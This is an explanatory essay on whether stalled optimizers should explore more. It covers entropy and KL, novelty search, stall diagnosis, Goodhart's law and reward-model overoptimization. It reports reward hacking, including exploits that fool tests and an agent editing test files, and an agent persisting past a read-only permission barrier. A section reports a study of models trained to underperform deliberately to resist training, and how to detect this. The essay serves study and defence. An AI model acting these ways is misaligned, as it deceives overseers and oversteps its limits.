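# Should an optimizer explore harder when progress stalls?

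## What pushing harder means when an optimizer is stuck

An optimizer is any process that searches for behavior that scores high on an objective. Examples include a training run that adjusts a language model, a loop that rewrites programs and keeps the better ones, and an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a command line) working on a task. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes their common form as a space of options, a function that scores each option, and a choice of some option that scores high. The objective is that function.

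The grader is whatever computes the score, such as a suite of software tests, a proof checker or a second model that reads the answers. Its score is a proxy for what people want and can be wrong. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for collecting dirt, and so might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. An attempt that scores well by using an error in the grader or the environment is an exploit, and researchers call the practice reward hacking.

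A plateau is a stretch in which further attempts or updates do not raise the score. The usual remedy is to increase search pressure, a broad term for how strongly a process selects for score or pushes toward new behavior. People can do this by making more attempts, selecting more strictly for score, making larger changes between attempts, or adding bonuses for variety. Stricter selection narrows the search around whatever already scores best, while a bonus for variety broadens it. At a plateau, people mostly try to increase variety.

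A policy is the rule, usually a probability distribution, by which a system chooses its actions. A system that learns as it goes has to divide its attempts between exploitation, which means repeating or refining what has scored well, and exploration, which means trying something else in case it scores better. *APEX* (2026) tested an agent with a memory of its earlier episodes in a five-by-five maze, over 20 episodes of 10 steps each. The agent settled on a route that reliably reached a cell worth 40 points, but it never found the cell worth 80, which a version with no memory occasionally found. In three text adventure games, the agent with a memory mostly had a higher average score but a lower best score than the version without one. The best score matters to someone looking for one good program, while the average matters to someone running a customer service agent.

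### Variety and distance as numbers

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. Take a policy with two actions, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Its entropy is

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 nats,

where a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give. An even split has entropy ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which is the most that two actions allow. A policy that always picks A has entropy zero. An entropy bonus is a reward term that pays a policy for spreading its probability over more actions.

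KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from a reference policy, meaning some familiar policy such as the model before training. It is the average log-ratio between the two sets of probabilities, with the average taken over the new policy's choices. Let the 0.9/0.1 policy be the reference, and suppose that training has moved the system to an even split. The divergence is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

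Only the term for B, the action that used to be rare, adds to the divergence, since the term for A is negative. If the reference policy never took B, the divergence would be infinite.

The same change therefore adds 0.368 nats of entropy and 0.511 nats of distance from the reference. An entropy bonus rewards the change, while a KL budget (a limit or penalty on that distance) discourages it. The two don't always conflict. If the even split were the reference and training had narrowed the policy to 0.9/0.1, an entropy bonus would pull the policy back toward the reference. Neither entropy nor distance depends on what A and B do, so correcting a typo and deleting a folder count the same if their probabilities are the same.

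### A model, a program search and an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a model by sampling attempts, scoring them and shifting probability toward the ones that scored well. If no attempt scores, there is nothing to shift toward. This is common with long chains of reasoning because, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out, the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the chain. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, a ten-step solution is entirely correct about 35% of the time and a fifty-step solution about 0.5%. Exploration comes mainly from the randomness of sampling, which engineers adjust through entropy terms and through temperature, which flattens or sharpens the model's choice of the next word fragment. *LAD* (2026) reviews work by several groups that found entropy collapses early in training on automatically checked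 answers, which leaves little variety in the model's attempts at the hard problems that remain.

In a program search, the language model usually stays fixed. In the cycle that *AdaEvolve* (2026) describes, the system picks a parent program from an archive, has the model write a changed version, runs the evaluator on it, and adds the result to the archive. To exploit, the system picks parents in proportion to their scores and prompts the model for refinements. To explore, it picks parents at random and prompts for something unlike them. *AdaEvolve* argues that when gains vanish, the search needs either more variance or a new direction.

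An agent differs from both in that its attempts often act on things that people use. Developers have reason to want more exploration here too. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that agents trained mainly to complete tasks often start exploiting before they know their surroundings, although naive exploration can also make their results worse. But some agents are stuck on problems that exploration can't solve. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to fix a bug in a Python library whose source folder was read-only and belonged to the administrator account. Within five steps it had seen enough to establish that only a person with higher privileges could restore access, but it kept trying until its budget ran out. This is over-persistence, which means continuing after the evidence shows that the task can't be finished within the rules. One source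 of it is the persistence that developers deliberately build into agents to improve results on long tasks, as *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) notes.

### The case for variety

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) makes the most radical case for variety, which is that a search should stop using the objective as a guide altogether. The paper is concerned with deception, where the objective steers a search the wrong way. In a Chinese finger trap, for example, pulling your fingers apart gets you nowhere, and you escape by pushing them together, which looks like a step backward. Selection that rewards only visible progress discards such stepping stones.

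Novelty search, their alternative, rewards a candidate for behaving unlike anything the search has produced before. The researcher first decides what counts as behavior, for example the place where a robot ends up. The algorithm then scores each candidate x by how thinly populated its neighborhood is:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × the sum of the distances from x to its k nearest neighbors.

The neighbors come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates that were novel when they first appeared. Candidates in sparse regions become the parents of the next generation. The search uses the goal only to decide when to stop, by checking whether a candidate has reached it.

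In the main experiment, Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through mazes with dead ends close to the goal. They ran the same evolutionary algorithm with the same settings and changed only the reward. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal solved the task in 3 of 40 runs, and rewarding novelty solved it in 39 of 40. Selecting parents at random solved it in 4, so rewarding closeness did no better than random selection on this maze. Both methods solved an easier maze every time, but novelty search needed about a third as many evaluations. With a simulated two-legged walker, novelty search produced gaits that covered 4.04 meters on average, compared with 2.88 meters for a search that rewarded distance.

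Lehman and Stanley then removed two of the outer walls. The robot could now keep reaching new places in empty space without learning anything about mazes, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Searching with the objective did no better, succeeding in 2 of 100. So novelty search depends on an environment that keeps the number of possible behaviors small. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination* (Meyerson and Miikkulainen, 2017) makes a similar criticism. In a large space of behaviors, novelty search can mostly explore regions that don't lead to a solution, and restoring the objective helps refocus it. Lehman and Stanley themselves warn against concluding that novelty search is "better". The broader claim that has lasted, from *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, is that the more ambitious an objective is, the less information its gradient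 carries about how to reach it.

*ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent argument that does not depend on mazes. It considers a program search in which the score depends on one of two ideas, say the starting layout or the refinement procedure, but nobody knows which. Suppose every program the search evaluates contains both ideas or neither. The scores then look the same whichever idea matters, so the search ends with the same answer, or the same mix of answers, in either case. But the best program differs between the two cases, so in at least one of them the search misses it half the time or more. If the best program beats every other by at least Δ, the expected shortfall in that case is at least Δ/2, and more evaluations of the same kind cannot lower that minimum. Searches drift into this condition as they concentrate around their best programs, because the ideas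 those programs share stop varying.

Researchers who train language models also argue that exploration is necessary to keep a policy out of local optima, where every small change lowers the score. *Experience is the Best Teacher* (2026) makes this argument but adds that current exploration methods rarely produce attempts beyond what the underlying model could already do.

All of this evidence concerns reaching a higher score, and the theorem's shortfall is also measured in score. A higher score is enough in the maze, because the robot's position is hard to fake and a simulated crash does no harm. But if a grader has an exploitable flaw, a search that varies its ideas will also be better at finding that flaw.

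### The case for caution

People check a grader on the kinds of attempts they have seen. Demski and Garrabrant discuss what happens with other kinds in terms of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimize for it. In the version they call extremal, the measure and the goal agree over the usual range of cases, but strong optimization pushes the search outside that range. Weak optimization may not reveal the problem, because it stays within the range. They had hard selection in mind, but a novelty bonus is designed to push the search outside the usual range, and it can do so without selecting hard for anything.

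Past safety tests have a similar weakness, which *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) illustrates with an invented word. Given any condition that holds throughout training and fails afterward, a response is "saferous" if it is safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in training is then also saferous, so the training data alone cannot show which of the two the system has learned. Favoring "safe" as the simpler and therefore likelier rule is often good enough in ordinary life, but the condition can be as mundane as the agent never having come across a working administrator password.

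As in the theorem about the two ideas, evidence in which a factor never varies cannot show whether that factor matters. Someone who wants a better program should therefore vary that factor. But the first attempt outside the old conditions is also the first test of whether doing so causes damage, so anyone worried about damage should make that attempt where a bad result would do little harm.

In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) apply this worry to systems that produce novelty without end. They argue that even if an output's estimated risk is acceptable today, later, more novel outputs may exceed the acceptable level, so passing a safety check now doesn't show that the system will stay safe. Part of this conclusion follows from their definition, under which novelty means that outputs become harder to predict for an observer who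 learns nothing new. But the definition also requires that an observer who has seen more of the history predicts better, so testing that is updated as the search proceeds might keep up. A short push at a plateau is also a milder case than the endless novelty they discuss.

There is also some evidence from practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It also credits long-running models with solving difficult, open-ended problems, so the same persistence produced both the benefit and the failures. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), treats choosing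 which tasks to oversee as a separate problem from the quality of the oversight.

The two camps overlap, since Lehman, who helped invent novelty search, is also one of the three researchers who described the vacuum cleaner. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies pursuing a technology, one with free research and open publication and the other with a central agency that controls both. The controlled society may hardly progress, while the free one may publish a better weapon. Ecoffet and colleagues leave open how to get most of the benefit with little of the risk. Whether a particular stuck optimizer should explore harder depends largely on how often its attempts produce good solutions, exploits and damage.

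### A software repair example

Suppose a system samples independent attempts at a software repair. Each attempt runs from reading the bug report to submitting changed code, and is graded by a suite of tests. The probabilities below are invented and rounded for easy arithmetic. They describe the reference policy before anyone raises the pressure.

| What one attempt contains | Symbol | Probability | Average frequency |
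|---|---|---|---|
| An honest fix, on an ordinary task | p | 0.10 | 1 in 10 |
| An honest fix, on a stuck task | p | 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |
| An exploit that fools the tests | f | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| A damaging action | c | 0.000001 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

An honest fix repairs the bug and passes the tests. An exploit passes the tests without repairing the bug, for instance by returning the expected answers for exactly the inputs that the tests use. A damaging action does harm beyond the task, such as permanently deleting data. The tests do not measure damage, so a damaging attempt may receive any score. The ordinary task and the stuck one have the same f and c and differ only in p.

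## Finding out why progress has stopped

On the stuck repair task in the example above, 1,000 attempts would have about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of containing no honest fix, compared with 100% if no fix existed. A long run of failures is therefore weak evidence of why the search is stuck, and the right response depends on the cause. More variety can help a search that has settled on a poor idea. It wastes money if the program already has the best possible score, and it may do harm if the solution requires a permission the agent lacks.

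### A rule for noticing a stall

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, give an explicit rule for deciding that a program search has stalled. Their system, EvoTrias, has coding agents write candidate programs and a private evaluator score them. Let b_n be the best score after n valid programs. The rule compares it with the best score w valid programs earlier:

I_n = (b_n − b_{n−w}) / max(|b_{n−w}|, ε),

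where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A window is stalled if I_n ≤ 0. Since the best score so far can never fall, this means that none of the last w valid programs set a new best. When P windows in a row have stalled, and the newest program isn't a new best, the system asks a model for new directions. The defaults are w = 5 and P = 4.

Suppose the best score after each of the first six valid programs is 0.70, 0.74, 0.78, 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, and nothing beats 0.82 afterward. (The scores are invented.)

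| Valid program | Best so far | Best five programs earlier | Improvement | Stalled windows in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 17.1% | 0 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 5.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 2.5% | 0 |
| 11 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 | 2 |
| 13 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 | 3 |
| 14 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 | 4, so the system asks for directions |

The request comes eight valid programs after the last improvement, which is the earliest that the default settings allow.

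A search that is working well can easily fail eight times in a row. If every new program had a 10% chance of beating the best one, eight in a row would all fail to do so 43% of the time. Ai and colleagues audited 66 runs of 50 attempts each and counted 149 requests; 60 of the runs had at least one. An alarm that goes off in nearly every run is little help in working out what is wrong in any of them. That is tolerable in EvoTrias because a false alarm wastes only a few suggestions, but the same alarm would be a poor trigger for giving an agent more permissions.

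The rule can also miss a stall. Suppose the programs have stopped getting better, but the grader adds independent random error to each score. The nth score is the highest so far with probability 1/n, so there is a 44% chance that at least one of programs 11 to 18 looks like a new best and resets the count. The rule also counts only valid programs, so it doesn't trigger if the evaluator breaks and rejects everything.

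### Ceilings, impossible tasks and broken environments

A search that has reached the best possible score should stop. The usual sign that it has done so is that separate runs end on the same score. One task in *Where Autonomy Belongs* is to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A run with a weaker model began 10.3% behind a run with a stronger one, caught up by attempt 24, and finished on the same score. On a signal-filtering task, the two runs began almost level, but the weaker model was 12.6% behind after 50 attempts. A lack of progress on the filtering task is therefore much less likely to mean that the search has reached the best possible score.

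Agreement between runs is good evidence of a ceiling only if the runs are independent. In another run, EvoTrias had to place 14 points so that the smallest distance between any two was as large as possible relative to the largest. The search stalled at 0.9931, on a scale where 1 matches an earlier published solution, and a new formulation of the problem raised the score to 0.99944. Three different methods then returned 0.99944 again, but this was weak evidence of a ceiling because each method either started from the earlier best solution or had instructions to return it if it found nothing better. A different solver then reached 1.000013, and small perturbations of the old solution reached 1.0000159, a gain of about 0.06%. A better test is to start several runs from scratch without letting them share results. Where a proven upper bound exists, reaching it confirms that no further improvement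 is possible.

On an impossible task, by contrast, varied attempts keep running into the same obstacle. Sampling more attempts is a bad way to confirm that a task is impossible. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one honest fix on the stuck repair task, an engineer would need about 30,000 attempts, which would also include about 30 exploits on average. It takes less work to look for a condition that no permitted attempt can change, such as a missing password, a read-only folder, or two requirements that contradict each other.

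If the environment is broken, unrelated attempts tend to start failing at the same time. You can check for this by resubmitting an attempt that passed before. EvoTrias stores short notes on lessons from its attempts, and Ai and colleagues put failures of the evaluation machinery in a separate category, which includes outages, timeouts and failures that nobody could reproduce. Without this separation, the search might abandon a good idea because a server was down during the attempt.

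### When the grader cannot tell attempts apart

A common way of training language models on checkable answers, called GRPO, samples a group of attempts at each problem and compares them with one another. Attempt i receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − μ) / (σ + ε),

where r_i is its reward and μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

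This happens often. If we use the probabilities from the repair example and count exploits as passes, all eight attempts in a group fail 43% of the time on the ordinary task and 99% of the time on the stuck one. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) explains that it also happens at the other extreme. A model that solves a problem 99% of the time gets all eight attempts right in 92% of groups.

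*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends logging the share of groups in which every attempt scored the same. In its own math runs, where answers were scored only as right or wrong, logging this share revealed that a plateau that looked like success came from a lack of signal. The guide advises changing the reward if most groups are uniform, and stopping if groups still differ while the average score is near a sensible ceiling. But uniform groups can be all correct or all incorrect, and the two cases call for opposite changes, so it is better to log their shares separately. Engineers also need to count the groups before any filtering, since some training runs discard uniform ones.

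If nearly every group fails, easier problems or partial credit, such as a reward for the fraction of tests passed, can restore a signal. More varied attempts can also restore it if the model can reach a solution. If nearly every group passes, the model needs harder problems.

A noisy grader gives different scores to equally good attempts. Grading one attempt several times measures this noise. If those scores vary as much as the scores of different attempts, the ranking is mostly luck, and exploring more will only produce more lucky scores.

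### Narrowing too early

Entropy collapse early in training often accompanies a plateau. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured how closely the two go together. They trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on math and coding problems for 2,400 update steps. On average, 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 steps. The relation between the two fitted a simple curve:

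R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is the average entropy per word fragment, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. When the entropy is gone, exp(H) is 1, so the curve puts a ceiling on accuracy at b − a. Take a = 0.10 and b = 0.60, which are invented values. Accuracy is then 0.328 at an entropy of 1 nat, 0.489 at 0.1 nats and 0.500 at zero. A run that is down to 0.1 nats has about one percentage point left to gain, however long it continues.

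Cui and colleagues attribute the decline in entropy to which actions training reinforces. Reinforcing a common action concentrates the model's probabilities further, while reinforcing a rare one spreads them out, and most of the reinforced actions are common. This explanation has held up better than their formula for the size of the change. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, compared the formula with the entropy changes in three training runs and found correlations between roughly zero and 0.05, compared with about 0.4 for their own formula. This criticism concerns how entropy changes from step to step, so it doesn't undermine the fitted curve.

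A more basic limitation is that the curve describes runs in which nobody intervened to keep entropy up. In such runs entropy falls and accuracy rises during training, so the two would track each other even if neither caused the other. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter math model with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. After an initial dip, entropy hovered around that level, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, kept rising. In an otherwise similar run without the bonus, accuracy rose quickly, then flattened and ended lower.

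Jin and colleagues also found that entropy doesn't reliably predict performance. The rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, 0.05 on the 2025 AIME problems and 0.63 on an instruction-following test. They used one model and Cui and colleagues used 11, so their result doesn't overturn the fits by Cui and colleagues. But it shows that a model can improve without losing entropy, and that the ceiling b − a need not hold once someone controls entropy.

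Some of the narrowing can happen before reinforcement learning starts, while the model is learning to imitate example answers. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compared five checkpoints (saved versions of a model), with three random seeds each. Checkpoints with higher entropy before reinforcement learning tended to later reach a higher peak chance of solving a problem within ten tries (rank correlation 0.69). The usual practice of choosing the checkpoint with the best single-try accuracy would have picked the worst one. Fifteen observations are few, and the proposed warning level of 0.18 nats is specific to the models tested. But checking entropy takes very little compute, because it needs no reinforcement learning.

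Low entropy can be a sign that a run has narrowed too early, but a model should also have low entropy once it has found the right answer. A more direct check is to sample many attempts at problems the model still fails and count the different approaches. If there are only one or two, an engineer can resume training from an earlier checkpoint, keep entropy higher, and see whether accuracy rises past the plateau.

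### Local optima and models that explore badly

The sign of a local optimum is a long run of small changes around one solution. Language models drift into this easily when they conduct the search themselves. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, gave models a fixed number of queries in three artificial tasks:

- In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve that has seven low hills and one tall, narrow one.
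- In TreeSearch, it explores a tree in which some branches pay well early and then level off, while others start low and end high.
- In MaxSatSearch, it sets 15 true-or-false variables, and two-thirds of the points depend on getting four particular variables right together.

For comparison, they wrote a simple program for each task. The HillSearch program, for instance, spreads 80% of its queries across the whole range and places the rest near the best point found. Each score below is the share of the maximum possible reward, averaged over at least 40 runs.

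| Searcher | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program, 48 queries | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5, one run of 48 queries | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5, best of four runs of 12 queries | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one run of 48 queries | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, best of four runs of 12 queries | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.63 |

In one failed HillSearch run, Qwen2.5-7B explored for six queries and spent the other 42 close to low hills. A larger budget helped the models less than it helped the simple programs. On HillSearch, GPT-5 scored 0.85 with 36 queries and 0.72 with 48. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5-mini, which scored 0.77 on the same task with minimal reasoning and 0.58 with a medium amount. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the results may not hold for current models.

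The separate runs are the most useful part for diagnosis. A single run of 48 queries could ask everything that four runs of 12 ask, so an ideal searcher would gain nothing from the split. JafariRaviz and colleagues show when a real one does. If q(x) is the chance of success with budget x, then p separate runs are better when

1 − (1 − q(x/p))^p > q(x).

Suppose a run of 48 queries succeeds 10% of the time and a run of 12 succeeds 5% of the time. Four independent 12-query runs use the same 48 queries, but at least one succeeds 1 − 0.95^4 = 18.5% of the time. Dividing the remaining budget among several fresh starts is therefore a way to test for a local optimum without extra queries. If one of them beats the old best, the search's own history was keeping it stuck. Replacing the history with periodic summaries that pointed out unexplored regions also raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on HillSearch from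 0.33 to as much as 0.62.

### When a model holds back

A model could also cause a plateau on purpose. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) use the title term for when a model strategically changes its exploration during reinforcement learning to influence the result. If the model never tries the good actions, its score stays flat and it looks unable to do better.

To test whether a model can resist reinforcement learning by failing deliberately, researchers trained Qwen3-14B to fail certain tasks on purpose, then tried to recover the ability with reinforcement learning. In the coding experiment, the cue for failing was a line of code that imports a package common in safety evaluations. The model passed about 65% of test cases without the line and about 20% with it. Reinforcement learning raised the score of a version lightly trained to fail to two or three times its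 starting level, but the score of a more thoroughly trained version stayed flat.

On multiple-choice biology questions, how a model failed mattered more than how reliably it failed. A model that tried to choose wrong answers went from 25% to over 50% correct during training, while a model that had learned to choose the shortest answer didn't improve. Its attempts at a question mostly gave the same answer and earned the same reward, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from. Sampling more attempts per question didn't help. Partial credit makes this kind of resistance harder, because different attempts pass different tests and so earn different rewards.

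Several checks can reveal that a model is holding back. An engineer can remove the signs of an evaluation from the prompt and see whether the score jumps, or run the same training on an unmodified control model. Adding small random changes to the weights normally makes a model worse, but it temporarily improved the coding model that was holding back. Brief training on correct examples worked best, with about 100 steps on filtered solutions from a smaller model restoring the thoroughly trained coding model's performance. Fast recovery shows that the model already had most of the ability, but not that it held back on purpose, since a model whose behavior had narrowed by accident might recover as quickly.

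There is little reason to suspect exploration hacking first. Jang and colleagues had to train the behavior in, and their models stated the plan in their written reasoning. Leading models rarely showed it when a prompt told them only that they were in training. Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points when it was given full information and an explicit strategy. When 12 models found information about their training in files, a judging model classed 17.9% of responses as exploration hacking even in the condition with the least information. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that current models don't do this spontaneously. However, none of these tests updated the models, so they show that models are willing to hold back but not whether they would succeed in resisting training.

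### Causes and tests

The cheapest order is to check the environment and the grader first, because a fault in either makes the other signs unreliable.

| Cause | Sign | Cheap test | Can more exploration help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken environment | Unrelated attempts start failing together | Resubmit an attempt that passed before | No. Repair it first |
| Grader gives uniform scores | Most groups all pass or all fail | Log the two shares separately | Sometimes, if all fail. If all pass, use harder problems |
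| Noisy grader | Small gains that don't last | Grade one attempt several times | No. It finds more lucky scores |
| Best possible score reached | Independent runs end on the same value | Compare with a proven bound or with fresh runs | No |
| Impossible task | Varied attempts meet the same obstacle | Look for a condition that no permitted attempt can change | No, and it may do harm |
| Policy narrowed too early | Entropy fell early and failed attempts look alike | Count approaches, then retrain from an earlier checkpoint with entropy held up | Yes |
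| Local optimum | Small changes around one solution | Split the remaining budget among fresh starts | Yes |
| Model withholds exploration | Flat score on some tasks or in some contexts only | Change the context, or train briefly on correct examples | Rarely by sampling more. Correct examples work better |

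## Checking whether the objective can bear more pressure

More exploration can free a stuck search, but when real solutions are rare, most of the attempts that pass an imperfect grader may be exploits. A plateau is therefore a bad time to select harder on that grader's scores.

### The honest share of passing attempts

Suppose the system in the software repair example samples attempts until one passes the tests, then submits that one. Each attempt is an honest fix with probability p, an exploit with probability f, and otherwise a failure. The chance that the first pass comes on attempt k and is honest is (1 − p − f)^(k−1) × p. Adding this up over every k gives

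honest share = p / (p + f).

On the ordinary task the share is 0.10/0.101, or 99%. On the stuck task it is 0.0001/0.0011, or 9%. The tests are equally good on both tasks, since f is the same, so the share falls only because honest fixes are much rarer on the stuck task.

More attempts don't change the share, but they raise the chance that something passes, which is 1 − (1 − p − f)^n after n attempts.

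| Task | Attempts allowed | Something passes | System submits an honest fix | System submits an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16 | 81.8% | 81.0% | 0.8% |
| Stuck | 16 | 1.7% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Stuck | 128 | 13.1% | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| Stuck | 1,024 | 67.6% | 6.1% | 61.5% |

With 1,024 attempts, the submitted code would be an exploit in ten cases out of eleven. Someone who saw only the test results would conclude that this many attempts usually break the plateau.

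Whether another attempt is worth making depends on how much harm an exploit does. If an honest fix is worth V and an undetected exploit does harm C, an attempt gains value on average only if pV > fC, or C/V < p/f. The ratio p/f is 100 on the ordinary task and 0.1 on the stuck one. On the stuck task, each attempt loses value on average if the harm from an exploit is more than a tenth of the value of a fix, even if computing is free.

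The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p and f stay fixed. This fits repeated sampling from one model but not training, which changes both. It also assumes that the tests accept every honest fix. If they accepted only half, p would have to be halved. Finally, it assumes that nobody reviews passing code before it goes into use and that the system treats all passes alike. A program search that ranks passing programs by speed could do worse than the formula suggests, because a program that looks up stored answers is often the fastest.

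A new method changes the share only if it changes the ratio of p to f. Making both ten times as likely leaves the share at 9%. If a better idea about the bug raises p a hundredfold and f only tenfold, both become 0.01 and the share rises to 50%. This is the best argument for exploring at a plateau, but it applies only to exploration that brings in relevant new ideas. There is no reason to expect variety for its own sake to raise p more than f. Tests that catch nine exploits in ten would also raise the share from 9% to 50%, though honest fixes would stay as rare as before. With a proof checker, f is close to zero and the share stays close to 100% however long the search runs.

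### Long runs of failure

Nobody knows p in advance, but a long run of failures is evidence that it is low. Suppose nine tasks in ten are ordinary, one in ten is stuck, and we can't tell them apart. The chance that a pass is genuine is 99% on the first attempt. After 50 failures, the task is very probably stuck, and the chance that a pass on the next attempt is genuine falls to 82%. After 100 failures, it falls to 11%.

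Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in real data in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They sampled solutions to short Python tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the benchmarks' original tests as the grader and a much larger set of tests to check which passing solutions were correct. One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also cut off everything after the decimal point, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Such a mistake gets past the grader just as a deliberate exploit would, even though it involves no plan to cheat.

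Their figures for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, can be put directly into the formula. On HumanEval, 58% of tasks were easy for the model, which solved them 87% of the time. It solved the other 42%, the hard tasks, 13% of the time. The tests accepted about a quarter of incorrect solutions. The honest share is therefore 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones, and a single failure raises the chance that a task is hard from 42% to 83%. Here f is also higher on hard tasks, because more of the attempts are wrong, so keeping f constant makes the repair example lenient.

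Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct submission a reward of 1 and each incorrect one a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, even if computing was free. In a simplified model of the process with a penalty of 10, almost every language model did best by making no attempts. Resampling also can't raise accuracy above the share of passing solutions that are correct, and for several weaker models that share was below GPT-4o's single-try accuracy.

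The models were from 2024 or earlier and worked on short exercises, and most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. With more attempts, the rate of false passes rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference. An engineer should therefore measure p and f for their own system instead of adopting a limit of five attempts.

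### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Exploits are one way a score can diverge from a goal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes Manheim and Garrabrant's four forms of Goodhart's law: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. The forms tend to appear in roughly that order as optimization gets stronger.

Regressional failure needs only noise. If the score is the true value plus independent noise, the highest scorers are partly good and partly lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect when both parts follow a normal distribution and the noise averages zero:

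expected true value = average + (score − average) × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise)).

If the goal and the error have equal variance, a candidate that scores two points above the mean is actually one point above it, on average. Selecting harder therefore still helps, but the goal improves by less than the score. This no longer holds if large errors are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the error has a heavier tail than the goal, the top scores can go with worse results.

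In causal failure, the score tracks the goal only because both have a common cause. Informative answers tend to be long, so a grader may learn to reward length. Once the search can change length independently of content, it can raise the score by adding padding. In extremal failure, longer answers may have been better up to 500 words, the range in which people checked the grader, but the grader still rewards extra length at 5,000.

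Adversarial failure requires an optimizer that can manipulate the grader, such as a coding agent that edits the test files. A weak optimizer cannot do this, so testing the grader under mild pressure won't reveal the problem. A grader that has held up until progress stalls may have faced only the milder forms of failure. The forms don't always appear in the same order as pressure increases, however, since a novelty bonus can bring on extremal failure early.

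### The overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurement of this process, using GPT-3 models. They studied reward models, which learn from comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one. They called this score the gold reward.

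They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that scores highest. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the grader's errors pull it back down. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the peak is 0.80 at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 147 answers. With 60,000 answers, the divergence is 10 nats and the gold reward has fallen to 0.53, although the small reward model's score has kept rising.

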